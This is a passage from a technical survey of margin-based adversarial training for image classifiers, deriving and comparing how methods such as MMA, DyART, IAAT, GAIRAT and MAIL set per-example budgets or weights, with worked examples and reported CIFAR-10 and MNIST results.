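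ReLU networks violate the smoothness condition wherever a unit switches on or off. Ding and colleagues therefore give a separate result based on directional derivatives, which measure the rate of change along one direction and can exist where an ordinary gradient does not. The l-infinity norm is also difficult because it has corners. The closest boundary point often lies at a corner, where many pixel values change by the same amount. Xu and colleagues point out that the formula in the MMA paper does not cover this norm, and they derive one that does.

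Even where the formula holds, MMA treats its factor μ as a constant during training, as Xu and colleagues note. Because μ is positive, this does not change the direction of the update for a single image, but it changes how much each image in a batch counts, so MMA does not exactly follow the gradient of its own objective. For example, if two images have gradient norms of 150 and 300 at their closest boundary points, the gradient of their total margin gives the first twice the weight of the second, while MMA gives them about the same weight.

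Keeping the factor takes little extra computation. Atzmon and colleagues write the position of a boundary point p as a function of the weights. With F = −L and θ₀ for the current weights, it is

p(θ) = p − ∇_x F(p, θ₀) · F(p, θ) / ‖∇_x F(p, θ₀)‖²

The input gradient at p stays fixed during the update, so the formula amounts to adding one linear layer to the network. Differentiating the l2 distance between x and p(θ) then gives the complete margin gradient when p is the closest boundary point.

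### When the attack finds the wrong point

An attack on a deep network is rarely guaranteed to find the closest boundary point. Suppose the network is correct between −1 and 1.5, the image is at 0, and the attack finds the boundary at 1.5. An update that shifts both boundaries to the right by 0.1 raises the measured distance from 1.5 to 1.6 but reduces the margin from 1 to 0.9.

The gradient formula remains valid at a locally closest point, which is closer to the image than the boundary points around it. There it describes how the distance to that part of the boundary changes. Xu and colleagues argue that this still gives information about how the boundary moves, especially when the distance is small. They also warn that the globally closest point can jump to a remote part of the input space as the boundary moves. A derivative computed before such a jump does not predict the margin after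 it.

MMA's search often does not produce even a locally closest point, because it looks for the boundary along one fixed direction. Let u be that direction, scaled to length one, and let η be the distance at which it crosses the boundary. Differentiating L(ηu, θ) = 0 gives

∇_θ η = −∇_θ L / (u · ∇_δ L)

The denominator is positive wherever the path crosses from the correctly classified region into a misclassified one. Lowering the loss at the crossing therefore increases the distance along u, but the distance in other directions can still shrink. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee an optimal δ*, and note that fixed-budget adversarial training has the same problem with its inner maximization. They argue that the approximation is good enough because the margins they measured grew during training.

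### From the logit margin to cross-entropy

The logit margin loss is awkward to train on because it depends on only one wrong class at a time. When two wrong classes exchange places as the strongest competitor, its gradient jumps. Ding and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth function, which gives the soft logit margin loss:

L_soft = log Σ over j ≠ y of exp(f_j) − f_y

For K classes it satisfies

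L_soft − log(K − 1) ≤ L ≤ L_soft

If the scores are 7, 4 and 1 and the first class is correct, L is −3 and L_soft is about −2.95. The difference is small because one wrong class has a much higher score than the other. The difference is largest when all wrong classes have the same score, where it equals log(K − 1). For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, this maximum is about 2.2.

Because L_soft is never smaller than L, it reaches zero at or before the decision boundary. The length of the shortest perturbation that brings L_soft to zero is therefore a lower bound on the margin, and training on L_soft increases this bound. The bound can be loose. For example, if the dual norm of the score gradient near the boundary is 60, a difference of 2.2 in the loss corresponds to a distance of about 0.037, which is more than the usual perturbation budget of 8/255.

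The soft loss also partly restores the incentive to enlarge the scores. Multiplying all the scores by a factor above one makes the strongest wrong class dominate the sum, which moves the point where L_soft is zero closer to the true boundary. The measured lower bound on the margin therefore grows, even though the margin stays the same. This effect disappears with only two classes, because the soft and hard losses are then identical.

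Cross-entropy is a function of the soft loss:

cross-entropy = log(1 + exp(L_soft))

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the gradient of L_soft multiplied by the total probability the network gives to the wrong classes. This probability is 0.5 where L_soft is zero, and between 0.5 and 0.9 on the true decision boundary of a ten-class network. Since the factor is always positive and varies little there, Ding and colleagues use cross-entropy both at the boundary points and at misclassified images. The boundary part of the method therefore needs no special loss function, and any existing adversarial training program can compute its update.

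### Finding the boundary point

For each correctly classified image, MMA stores a perturbation length from the last time the image appeared in training. The next search starts from that length and has three steps:

1. PGD looks for the perturbation with the highest loss within the stored length. The result is δ₁.
2. If δ₁ causes an error, the algorithm searches for the boundary between the image and x + δ₁. If it does not, the search continues outward in the same direction, up to a maximum length.
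3. Bisection repeatedly tests the middle of the remaining interval and keeps the half that contains the boundary. The length it finds becomes the stored length for the next visit.

Bisection takes ten steps, which narrows the interval by a factor of 1,024. Each step needs the network's scores but no gradient, so it takes less computation than a PGD step. The maximum length is 1.05 times d_max so that the algorithm can identify images whose measured distance exceeds d_max and leave them out of the boundary loss. All stored lengths start at a small minimum value.

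The stored length matters because PGD solves a different problem from finding the margin. PGD maximizes the loss within a ball, while the margin is the length of the shortest perturbation with a loss of zero. The two problems have the same solution, δ*, when the radius of the ball equals the margin, because the highest loss in the ball is then zero.

A radius that is too large can lead PGD in the wrong direction. Suppose the boundaries are again at −1 and 1.5, and the loss rises by 0.2 per unit beyond the left one and by 4 per unit beyond the right one. With a stored length of 2, the loss is 0.2 at the left end and 2 at the right end, so PGD moves right and bisection returns 1.5. On the next visit the stored length is 1.5, and the loss is 0.1 at the left end and zero at the right end. PGD moves left, and bisection finds the correct margin of 1.

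This correction works only if PGD finds the highest loss in the ball and the network changes little between visits. Bisection can also introduce error, because it may not return the nearest crossing if the path enters and leaves the correct region several times.

### The loss used in practice

Training only on misclassified images and boundary points turned out to work poorly. Ding and colleagues report that it made the loss very flat around the training images, so PGD had difficulty finding good directions. They therefore add the cross-entropy of all clean images in the batch:

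total loss = 1/3 · clean loss + 2/3 · MMA loss

A correctly classified image within d_max of the boundary gets one third of its weight at the clean input and two thirds at the boundary point. A correctly classified image farther than d_max from the boundary gets only the one-third weight at the clean input. A misclassified image gets its full weight at the clean input, because both parts use that input.

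The margin derivation does not cover the clean part of the loss, which again rewards larger scores. The gains in robust accuracy that Ding and colleagues measured therefore result from the combined loss, and the proposition explains only the boundary part.

### What a fixed budget does to the margin

The same reasoning gives an account of fixed-budget adversarial training. Let ρ be the highest logit margin loss within a budget ε before an update, and suppose the update reduces that highest loss. No perturbation within the budget reaches ρ any longer, so the shortest perturbation that reaches ρ has become longer than ε. Theorem 3.1 of the MMA paper relates this length to the margin:

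- If ε equals the margin, ρ is zero. The length is the margin itself, so the margin increases.
- If ε is smaller than the margin, ρ is negative. A perturbation that causes an error has to reach ρ as well, so the length is a lower bound on the margin, and this bound increases.
- If ε is larger than the margin, ρ is positive. Any perturbation that reaches ρ already causes an error, so the length is an upper bound on the margin. Only this upper bound is certain to increase.

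The proof needs no derivatives and holds for steps of any size, provided the highest loss within the budget really decreases.

In one dimension, let d be the size of the perturbation and let the loss before the update be d − 1, so the margin is 1. The table shows one possible update for each kind of budget. An arrow separates the value before the update from the value after it.

| Budget | Loss after the update | Highest loss within the budget | Length in the theorem | Margin |
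| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.5(d − 0.9) | −0.5 → −1 | 0.5 → 0.7 (lower bound) | 1 → 0.9 |
| 1 | d − 1.2 | 0 → −0.2 | 1 → 1.2 (exact) | 1 → 1.2 |
| 2 | (0.5/1.2)(d − 0.8) | 1 → 0.5 | 2 → 3.2 (upper bound) | 1 → 0.8 |

At a budget of 2, the update halves the adversarial loss but makes the network less robust. A perturbation of size 0.9, which was harmless before the update, now causes an error. The loss at the edge of the budget fell because its slope decreased, even though the point where the loss crosses zero moved closer to the image.

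The margin can shrink when the budget is too small, as the first row shows, but it cannot fall below the budget. No perturbation up to 0.5 caused a misclassification before the update, and none does after it. Some of the improvement may also come only from scaling up the scores. Multiplying all scores by ten would raise the lower bound from 0.5 to 0.95 but leave the margin at 1.

A budget above the margin gives no such protection. If the network assigns equal scores to all classes for every input, the logit margin loss is zero everywhere. At a budget of 2, this would lower the loss from 1 to 0, although the margin would also be zero. This may explain why the smallest networks of Mądry and colleagues predicted a single class for every image after training against PGD. Most margins are small at the start of training, so a fixed budget of 8/255 exceeds nearly all of them. Ding and colleagues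 therefore also tried a variant of fixed-budget training in which the budget grows linearly from zero to its final value.

For cross-entropy, the theorem holds with the soft margin in place of the margin. Cross-entropy increases whenever L_soft does, so the same perturbation maximizes both, and an update that lowers the maximum of one also lowers the maximum of the other. The exact case then occurs when the budget equals the distance at which L_soft reaches zero.

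The theorem applies to one image at a time, whereas a training step lowers the average loss over a batch and can raise the loss for some of its images. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues applied a step of fixed-budget training at 8/255 to a network with ordinary training and to one with partial adversarial training. They then used the margin gradient to compute whether the boundary moved toward or away from each image in the batch. Among correctly classified images with margins below 8/255, the boundary moved closer to 28.8% in the first network and 29.4% in the second. Because the budget exceeded the margin of every one of these images, the theorem allows a step to shrink their margins even when the batch contains a single image. The measurement does not distinguish this effect from that of conflicts between images.

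## Rules that give each training example its own budget or weight

MMA trains each correctly classified image at its own boundary point, but it gives every image within d_max about the same influence on the update. Other methods give some images more influence than others. Xu and colleagues' Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART) uses a loss that favours images with small margins. The rest keep ordinary adversarial training and change either the size of each image's perturbation or how much its loss counts. Most of these use a proxy that takes less computation than the margin itself, such as whether one attack succeeds or how confident the network is. They set the wrong budgets or weights when the proxy ranks images differently from their true margins.

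### The speed of the decision boundary

Xu and colleagues treat training as a continuous motion of the weights θ and define the speed of the boundary relative to an image as the rate at which the image's margin R changes. Let φ be the logit margin, x̂ the closest boundary point, and θ′ the direction in which the weights move. Then

dR/dt = ∇_θ φ(x̂, θ) · θ′ / ‖∇_x φ(x̂, θ)‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1

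A positive speed means the boundary is moving away from the image. For gradient descent on a loss, θ′ is the negative gradient of that loss, so the formula can measure how any training method affects the margins, even one whose loss does not include the margin.

For most norms the derivation follows the same steps as the one for MMA, but the l-infinity norm needs a separate argument. Let J be the set of pixel values that x̂ changes by the full distance R. At a closest point, φ must fall as any value in J moves further from the original, and the derivative of φ with respect to every other pixel value must be zero. Otherwise a small adjustment would reach the boundary at a shorter distance. When the boundary moves, all values in J shift at the same rate s, which changes φ by −s times the sum of its absolute derivatives over J. This must cancel the change in φ from the weights, ∇_θ φ · θ′, because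 the point stays on the boundary. Solving for s gives the formula with q = 1.

### Margins that shrink during adversarial training

Xu and colleagues used this formula to calculate the figures given earlier: one step of fixed-budget training reduced the margins of 28.8% of vulnerable images (those with margins below 8/255) in one network and 29.4% in another. Both networks were versions of ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier. The first had 85% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, while the second had 75% clean accuracy and 42% accuracy under twenty steps of PGD.

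They located x̂ by running 100 iterations of Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), a minimum-norm attack that repeatedly projects onto a linearized boundary while staying close to the original image. They kept only the points that roughly met the conditions for a locally closest point, which left about 85% of the correctly classified images. They also replaced the networks' batch normalization layers, because these behave differently in training and testing and so produce two different boundaries.

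One batch is enough to show that a training step can shrink the margins of the images used to compute it. It doesn't show how much margin these images lose, because a tiny negative speed counts the same as a large one. The speed is also a derivative, so it may not match the effect of a real step, which has a finite size, and later batches may undo that effect. The percentages are uncertain too. With a hundred vulnerable images, a share near 29% has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the difference between the two networks is not meaningful.

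In a longer experiment, Xu and colleagues trained one network with a fixed budget and one with DyART, and computed the share of vulnerable images with shrinking margins at every iteration after the first ten epochs. This share was consistently lower for DyART, but it never reached zero for either method. For both methods, the share fell over time, while robust accuracy on the training images increasingly exceeded robust accuracy on the test images. Fewer shrinking margins in the training batches therefore do not guarantee larger margins on new images.

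### How DyART favours small margins

DyART assigns a cost to each margin:

h(R) = exp(−αR)/α if R < r₀, and 0 otherwise

The gradient of this cost is h′(R) · ∇_θ φ(x̂) / ‖∇_x φ(x̂)‖_q. The cost decreases as R grows, so training enlarges margins. Below r₀ the cost is convex, so increasing a small margin lowers it more than increasing a large margin by the same amount. The cutoff r₀ excludes images already far from the boundary.

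Suppose two images have margins of 2/255 and 12/255, and an update would move the boundary toward the first at speed 1 and away from the second at speed 2. The update would increase the average margin, so a method that maximizes that average would favor it. It would increase DyART's cost only if the first image counted more than twice as much as the second, which requires α to be above about 18. Xu and colleagues used α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255 in their main CIFAR-10 experiment. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the first image then counts only 1.12 times as much as the second, and no image below the cutoff counts more than 1.21 times as much as another. At this setting, the convex cost therefore gives only slightly more weight to images with smaller margins. Xu and colleagues also applied a DyART step to the two networks from the one-step measurement. On the network without robust accuracy, margins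 shrank for 15.3% of the images with margins below 4/255, compared with 29.2% under fixed-budget training.

Finding x̂ on the exact boundary takes too much computation for training, because FAB linearizes the boundary between the true class and every other class, with one backward pass per class. DyART therefore uses a soft boundary, where

f_y(x) − (1/β) log Σ over j ≠ y of exp(β f_j(x)) = 0

This soft logit margin is MMA's with an extra parameter β. Each true class has only one soft boundary, so each FAB iteration takes one backward pass regardless of the number of classes. With K classes, the logit margin on the soft boundary is at most log(K − 1)/β. For ten classes and the chosen β of 5, this bound is about 0.44, compared with 2.2 in MMA.

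Training uses twenty FAB iterations and discards about 5% of the points found for correctly classified images because they fail a quality check. The check omits one condition for a closest point in the l-infinity norm, that the derivatives outside J are close to zero, because meeting it would take far more iterations. The points used in training are therefore only approximately closest, and the gradient formula is not exact at them. Even with this shortcut, a training step took 1,171 milliseconds in a timing test, compared with 531 milliseconds for fixed-budget training with ten PGD steps.

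The full loss is the cross-entropy on all clean images plus λ times the average value of h over the soft margins, with λ = 1,000 in the main CIFAR-10 experiment. An image contributes to the second term only if it lies on the correct side of the soft boundary. Training starts with a burn-in period of ten epochs on clean images so that enough images qualify. When Xu and colleagues used a very low learning rate during this period, clean accuracy sometimes collapsed afterwards and training failed.

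### Budgets that follow the success of an attack

A simpler way to fit a budget to an image is to raise it when an attack fails and lower it when the attack succeeds. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, use this approach to improve clean accuracy at a given level of robustness. Their method, IAAT, stores a budget ε for every training image and updates it once per epoch:

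1. Run PGD with budget ε + γ. If the network still classifies the image correctly, propose ε + γ.
2. Otherwise run PGD with budget ε. If the network withstands it, propose ε.
3. If both attacks succeed, propose ε − γ.
4. Move the stored budget a fraction β of the way toward the proposal.

The network then trains on a PGD example made with the new budget, or on the clean image if it misclassifies that image. Almost every attack on an untrained network succeeds, which would shrink the budgets rapidly at the start. IAAT therefore begins with a warmup at one shared budget, usually for ten epochs on CIFAR-10.

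The proxy for the margin is the largest budget at which PGD fails. This proxy is too large when PGD misses a nearby adversarial example, and it lags when the margin changes. With γ = 2/255 and β = 0.1, for example, a budget can change by at most 0.2/255 per epoch, so it takes at least 40 epochs to rise from 8/255 to 16/255.

Customized adversarial training (CAT; Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) starts every image's budget at zero. At each visit, it attacks the image with budget ε + η, where ε is the image's stored budget and η is a small increment. If the attack fails, ε rises by η, up to a maximum. If it succeeds, ε stays the same. The network trains on the perturbation from that attack, so finding the budget requires no extra attacks. An image whose budget has stopped growing therefore trains at slightly more than its stored budget.

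CAT never shrinks an example's budget. If an image's margin reaches 6/255 and later falls to 3/255, its budget can stay near 6/255, twice the distance to the boundary, for the rest of training. One failed attack also raises the budget permanently, even if a stronger attack would have succeeded.

CAT also makes the training label less certain as the budget grows, because a network should not be fully confident about an image close to the boundary. With y as a vector that has a one for the true class and zeros elsewhere, the label becomes

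(1 − cε) · y + cε · u

where c is a constant and u is a random set of class probabilities. The printed algorithm has 1 − cε in front of both terms. That looks like a misprint, since for cε = 0.2 the label's entries would add up to 1.6 instead of 1.

### Budgets computed from the network's confidence

The margin-weighted perturbation budget (MWPB) of Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, needs no search. Let d be the probability of the true class minus the highest other probability at the clean image. The budget is

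ε = exp(α · d) · 8/255

For standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, Fakorede and colleagues set α to 0.58, which gives budgets from 4.5/255 for a confidently misclassified image to 14.3/255 for a confidently correct one. Because large budgets make early training difficult, they use 4/255 for every image in the first 80 of 110 epochs and then switch to the formula.

These budgets are not estimates of the margin. An image exactly on the boundary has a margin of zero but gets a budget of 8/255. For such an image, Ding and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that an upper bound on the margin grows. Fakorede and colleagues argue instead that a perturbation of a given size increases the loss more for images with a high clean loss, so images with a low loss need larger perturbations. They state the claim about loss increases as a theorem without any condition on the gradients, and in that form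 it is false. For example, two images in a two-class network could have score gaps of 1 and 2 that fall linearly by 10 and 100 per unit of l-infinity distance. A perturbation of 8/255 then raises the cross-entropy of the first image from 0.31 to 0.41, while the second, which has the lower clean loss, rises from 0.13 to 1.42.

A second version of the rule replaces d with the root mean square difference between the probability of the true class and the probabilities of all classes. This quantity is zero if all ten classes are equally likely and about 0.32 if the network is certain of a wrong class. With α = 0.62, the confidently misclassified image gets 9.7/255 and the image with equal class probabilities gets 8/255, which is the reverse of the intended order.

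A rule from 2026 uses confidence only to rank the images within a batch. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, apply it to training with one-step attacks, which takes much less computation than PGD training but can suffer from catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to stronger attacks. If r is an image's rank, its budget is

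ε = 8/255 + (2/255) · [tanh(r − 8) − tanh(120 − r)]

for a batch of 128. The function tanh is very close to −1 or 1 except near zero, so roughly the first eight images get 4/255, the last eight get 12/255, and everything between gets 8/255. Zhao and colleagues describe the ranking as running from most to least confident, but they also state that confident images should get larger budgets. The formula does this only if the ranking starts with the least confident image.

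Ranking makes each image's budget depend on the other images in the batch instead of on the absolute level of confidence. Some images get a budget of 4/255 even if every image in the batch is far from the boundary. The method also changes the labels of misclassified images and penalizes changes in the network's output, so its overall results do not isolate the effect of the budgets.

### Weights based on attack steps or probabilities

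Another group of methods attacks every image with the same budget and then changes how much each resulting loss counts. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, argue that even large networks lack the capacity to fit all adversarial examples, and should spend it on images near the boundary. Their method, GAIRAT, runs K steps of PGD and counts the number κ of steps before the network makes an error. The weight is

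w = (1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K)))/2

divided by the sum of the weights in the batch. Like most such methods, GAIRAT starts with a burn-in period in which all weights are equal.

With λ = 0 and K = 10, the weight is almost 1 at κ = 0, 0.98 at κ = 3, 0.02 at κ = 7 and 0.00005 at κ = 10. An image that survives the whole attack therefore has about 1/22,000 of the weight of one that the network misclassifies from the start.

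The step count is a crude measure of distance. Zhang and colleagues approximate the margin by multiplying the step count κ by the step size. With steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, four steps in a constant direction reach the limit, and later steps can only move within it. A count of seven would give an estimated margin of 14/255, although the perturbation never exceeds 8/255. All images still classified correctly after ten steps get the same weight, whether their margin is 9/255, 30/255, or much smaller but missed by PGD.

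Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, give an example of such a hidden error. PGD stalled after 14 steps on one CIFAR-10 image and still had not changed the prediction after 50, so the step count marked the image as very robust. A version of PGD with momentum and an adjustable step size succeeded at step 15. Their own method, MAIL, replaces the step count with the probability gap d that MWPB also uses, measured at either the clean or the attacked image. The weight before normalization is

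w = 1/(1 + exp(γ(d − b)))

where γ sets how sharply the weight falls and b where it falls. For standard adversarial training Wang and colleagues use γ = 10 and b = −0.5. At these values, an image that the attack brings exactly to the boundary has less than 1% of the weight of one that it pushes to a confident error. They also combine MAIL with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the predictions on clean and perturbed images. There they use γ = 2 and b = 0, and the largest possible weight is only about seven times the smallest.

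Wang and colleagues stress that the probability gap is continuous and does not depend on the path of the attack, but the gap at the attacked image does depend on where the attack ends. If PGD stalls at a harmless point, MAIL gives the image too little weight, much as GAIRAT does. Using the gap at the clean image avoids this problem, but that gap does not measure how steeply the scores change.

### The same two images under each rule

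A two-class network that is linear around two images shows how much the choice of proxy matters. Image A has a score gap of 3 and a gradient with an l1 norm of 60, so its l-infinity margin is 12.75/255. Image B has a gap of 6 and a norm of 300, so its margin is 5.1/255. The table lists weights before normalization. GAIRAT and MAIL attack with ten steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.

| Rule | Image A (margin 12.75/255) | Image B (margin 5.1/255) |
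| --- | --- | --- |
| IAAT, after the budgets settle | budget near 12.75/255 | budget near 5.1/255 |
| MWPB, α = 0.58 | budget 13.5/255 | budget 14.2/255 |
| GAIRAT, λ = 0 | weight 0.00005 | weight 0.98 |
| MAIL, clean image | weight 0.0000008 | weight 0.0000003 |
| MAIL, attacked image | weight 0.00004 | weight 0.99 |
| DyART, α = 3 | gradient factor 0.014 | gradient factor 0.003 |

The two rules that use confidence at the clean image rank the images in the wrong order. MWPB gives B a budget almost three times its margin, and MAIL gives B less weight than it gives A. The rules based on an attack rank the images correctly, but only because PGD works perfectly on a linear network. If the gradient near B were uninformative, these rules would also treat B as safe.

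DyART uses the correct margins but still multiplies B's score gradient by a smaller factor than A's. The scores change five times as steeply around B as around A, so raising the score gap by a given amount moves B's boundary only a fifth as far. At α = 3, the preference for small margins is much too weak to offset this. The factor is correct for DyART's objective, but if the two images' score gradients with respect to the weights are about the same size, A influences the update more than B does.

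### More or less emphasis near the boundary

GAIRAT and MAIL are meant to give images near the boundary more influence, while the budget rules are meant to give those images smaller perturbations. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested which images matter for robustness by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They attacked each correctly classified image with a budget of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual size, and counted it as a boundary image if the attack succeeded. Reducing the training budget of these images to 0.8/255 or zero hardly changed the network's robustness, though it did affect clean accuracy. The same reduction for the other correctly classified images made the network much less robust.

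Part of this contrast probably comes from the sizes of the two groups. In a larger network that Xu and colleagues trained with a fixed budget, AutoAttack at 2/255 lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 79.1%, so only about 7% of the test images had measured margins between zero and 2/255. Even fewer would fall below 0.8/255. Cutting the budget for a few percent of the images is a much smaller change than cutting it for most of them.

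*Robust Alignment* applies the finding by giving boundary images a small fixed budget and other correctly classified images the full one. The rule depends on a single threshold, so images with similar margins can get very different budgets. With a small budget of 0.8/255, an image with a margin of 0.7/255 would train at roughly its own margin, while one with a margin of 0.9/255 would train at the full 8/255, about nine times its margin.

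Zhao and colleagues split each batch of 128 into 32 groups by confidence and changed the budget of one group at a time. Lowering it from 8/255 to 4/255 for the least confident group raised clean accuracy by 1.06 percentage points and accuracy under PGD by 0.47. Raising it to 12/255 could trigger catastrophic overfitting for low-confidence images, but made the network slightly more robust for the most confident ones. The least confident images are mostly misclassified, so they are a different group from the boundary images in *Robust Alignment*. Both results are still evidence against concentrating training on the most vulnerable images, although neither experiment changed the loss weights that GAIRAT and MAIL adjust.

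## Training experiments reported by the methods' authors

The experiments used attacks of very different strength. Elsayed and colleagues used one-step and iterated gradient-sign attacks in 2018, while Xu and colleagues used the stronger AutoAttack in 2023. A weak attack gives only a loose upper bound on robust accuracy, so a higher figure in one paper does not show that its method is more robust than a method with a lower figure in another. The experiments all predate 2025, and their accuracies are now useful mainly for comparing each method with its rivals under the same attack.

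### Linearized losses against gradient-sign attacks

On MNIST, Elsayed and colleagues trained a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Six versions used the margin loss, applied at the input alone or at every layer, with distances in the l1, l2 or l-infinity norm. The baselines used cross-entropy or a hinge loss on the scores. On unperturbed digits, the cross-entropy and margin networks both reached 99.4% accuracy.

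Elsayed and colleagues used the one-step fast gradient sign method and its iterated version, which takes smaller steps from the original image and is essentially PGD without a random start. They ran both as white-box attacks, which use the gradients of the network under test, and as transfer attacks, which compute the adversarial examples on a different network. In a transfer attack from a cross-entropy network with a budget of 0.1, the best margin network kept 90% accuracy, compared with 67% for the cross-entropy network.

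A budget of 0.1 is not very demanding on MNIST. Ding and colleagues later attacked a similar small network at that budget with hundreds of PGD runs per image. The network kept 73.6% accuracy after ordinary training and 96.4% after adversarial training with a fixed budget of 0.1. The margin network's 90% is lower than that 96.4%, even though it faced a much weaker attack. In a white-box test with the one-step attack, however, one margin network outperformed the method of Mądry and colleagues. That attack depends on the network's own gradients, so either gradient masking or larger margins could explain the result.

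The CIFAR-10 network had 58 convolutional layers, with the margin loss applied at five of them, and every version was about 90% accurate on clean images. The l1 version was about 14 percentage points more accurate than the cross-entropy network on transferred adversarial examples with perturbations of up to 0.1. On ImageNet, an Inception-v3 network was 78% accurate on clean images with either the margin loss or cross-entropy. Its accuracy under the white-box one-step attack at 0.1 was 44% with the l1 margin loss and 33% with cross-entropy.

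The ordinary network's 33% accuracy probably means that the one-step attack was weak. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the attack's budget of 0.1 equals 25.5/255. Ding and colleagues' ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network had no accuracy left under PGD at only 4/255, although CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differ in many ways. The 11-point gain shows that the margin loss made one gradient step less harmful, but it does not show that the nearest misclassified point moved further away.

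Elsayed and colleagues also tracked the linearized distance at the input during CIFAR-10 training. Its average over test images was about 100 with the margin loss and 70 with cross-entropy. The margin loss is designed to increase this same estimate, so the higher average is not independent evidence of larger margins. A few images whose class scores barely change with the input can also raise the average substantially.

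The target margins γ in these CIFAR-10 runs were 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000, far above the average estimated margin. Most images therefore never reached the target, and the hinge did little to concentrate training on images near the boundary. The input part of the loss was close to simply maximizing the average distance, which Yan and colleagues found harmful in their own method. For the l-infinity norm, only an inflated estimate could reach the target, since two images cannot differ by more than 255 in any pixel value.

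The main advantage of the linearized loss was that it slowed training relatively little. Training took 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy, and a step on ImageNet took about 1.6 times as long. In a timing test by Xu and colleagues, adversarial training with ten PGD steps took more than eleven times as long per training step as ordinary training.

### Noisy labels and small training sets

Elsayed and colleagues expected large margins to help with other problems too. When they replaced 80% of the MNIST training labels with wrong ones, the l2 margin network classified 96.4% of the test digits correctly, compared with 93.9% for cross-entropy. The l-infinity version did slightly worse than cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, the l2 and l-infinity versions were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate than cross-entropy at noise levels from 0% to 80%.

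With only 68 MNIST training images, the l-infinity version beat cross-entropy by about 3.7 points. With 1% or 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data, the l1 version beat it by 2.5 points. The best norm varied by task, so choosing it in advance might have produced smaller gains. Adding adversarial examples to the training data did not help with noisy labels or small training sets.

Yan and colleagues ran similar tests on MNIST with their DeepFool-based loss and a network with two hidden layers. Trained with this loss on 20,000 images, the network had a test error of 1.54%, compared with 1.81% for ordinary training on all 60,000. When 55,000 of the 60,000 training images had random labels, the error stayed below 10%, while ordinary training gave more than 40%. They also wrote their own version of Elsayed and colleagues' loss, which improved on ordinary training with noisy labels but was consistently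 worse than the DeepFool-based loss.

These gains were measured on unperturbed test images, so they do not depend on the strength of an attack. They are the best-supported benefit of the linearized and DeepFool-based losses, but they do not prove that the margins grew. Many kinds of regularization reduce overfitting to wrong labels without moving the boundary away from the images.

### Distances measured with DeepFool

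Yan and colleagues measured distance by running DeepFool on the test images and averaging the l2 length of the perturbations. In the table, an arrow separates the results of ordinary training from those of training with the margin loss. LeNet, NIN and LiuNet are convolutional networks, and their versions differ between the two data sets.

| Data and network | Test error | Average DeepFool distance |
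| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 1.79% → 0.90% | 0.76 → 1.90 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.87% → 0.56% | 1.07 → 2.21 |
| MNIST, LiuNet | 0.41% → 0.33% | 1.60 → 3.41 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 14.93% → 13.87% | 0.16 → 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, NIN | 10.39% → 9.87% | 0.21 → 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10, LiuNet | 6.25% → 5.85% | 0.15 → 0.29 |

Training on DeepFool perturbations roughly doubled the DeepFool distance on MNIST and increased it by 43% to 93% on CIFAR-10. Clean error fell for every network, which is attractive because fixed-budget adversarial training usually raises it on CIFAR-10. However, DeepFool was used for both training and measurement. A network can increase its DeepFool distance by making DeepFool overshoot, and the table includes no second attack to rule this out.

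Even if the reported CIFAR-10 distances are accurate, they are small. The average perturbation needed to change the prediction of Yan and colleagues' best network had a length of only 0.30. By comparison, assuming both groups used pixel values from 0 to 1, Ding and colleagues trained MMA networks for the l2 norm that kept about 65% accuracy under perturbations of length 0.5. Part of the difference may arise because Yan and colleagues chose this version of their method to reduce error on unperturbed images.

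### MMA and fixed budgets

Ding and colleagues tested MMA much more severely. Their main CIFAR-10 experiment used WRN-28-4, a wide residual network with 28 layers and a width factor of 4. For each image and budget, they ran ten white-box PGD attacks of 100 steps from random starts. They also used the examples computed on all the other networks in the study, for a total of 320 attacks. They counted an image as robust only if all of them failed.

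In the table, PGD-8 is fixed-budget training at 8/255, and MMA-32 is MMA with a threshold d_max of 32/255. The last column averages clean accuracy and the accuracies at eight budgets from 4/255 to 32/255. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD-8 | 85.14 | 67.73 | 46.47 | 26.63 | 12.33 | 27.27 |
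| PGD-16 | 68.86 | 57.99 | 46.09 | 33.64 | 22.73 | 28.28 |
| PGD-24 | 10.90 | 10.60 | 10.34 | 10.11 | 10.00 | 9.95 |
| Budget growing to 24/255 | 58.36 | 49.05 | 41.13 | 32.10 | 23.76 | 26.53 |
| MMA-32, first run | 84.36 | 64.82 | 47.18 | 31.49 | 18.91 | 29.39 |
| MMA-32, second run | 84.76 | 64.41 | 45.95 | 30.36 | 18.24 | 29.08 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 70.96 | 52.92 | 33.04 | 18.23 | 30.46 |

At 8/255, MMA-32 did not beat fixed-budget training. The first MMA-32 run, reported in the main text, reached 47.18% and the second reached 45.95%; PGD-8 scored between them. At 12/255 and 16/255, both MMA runs beat PGD-8 by 4 to 7 points, far more than the difference between the runs. PGD-16 was more robust than MMA-32 at these budgets, but its clean accuracy was over 15 points lower.

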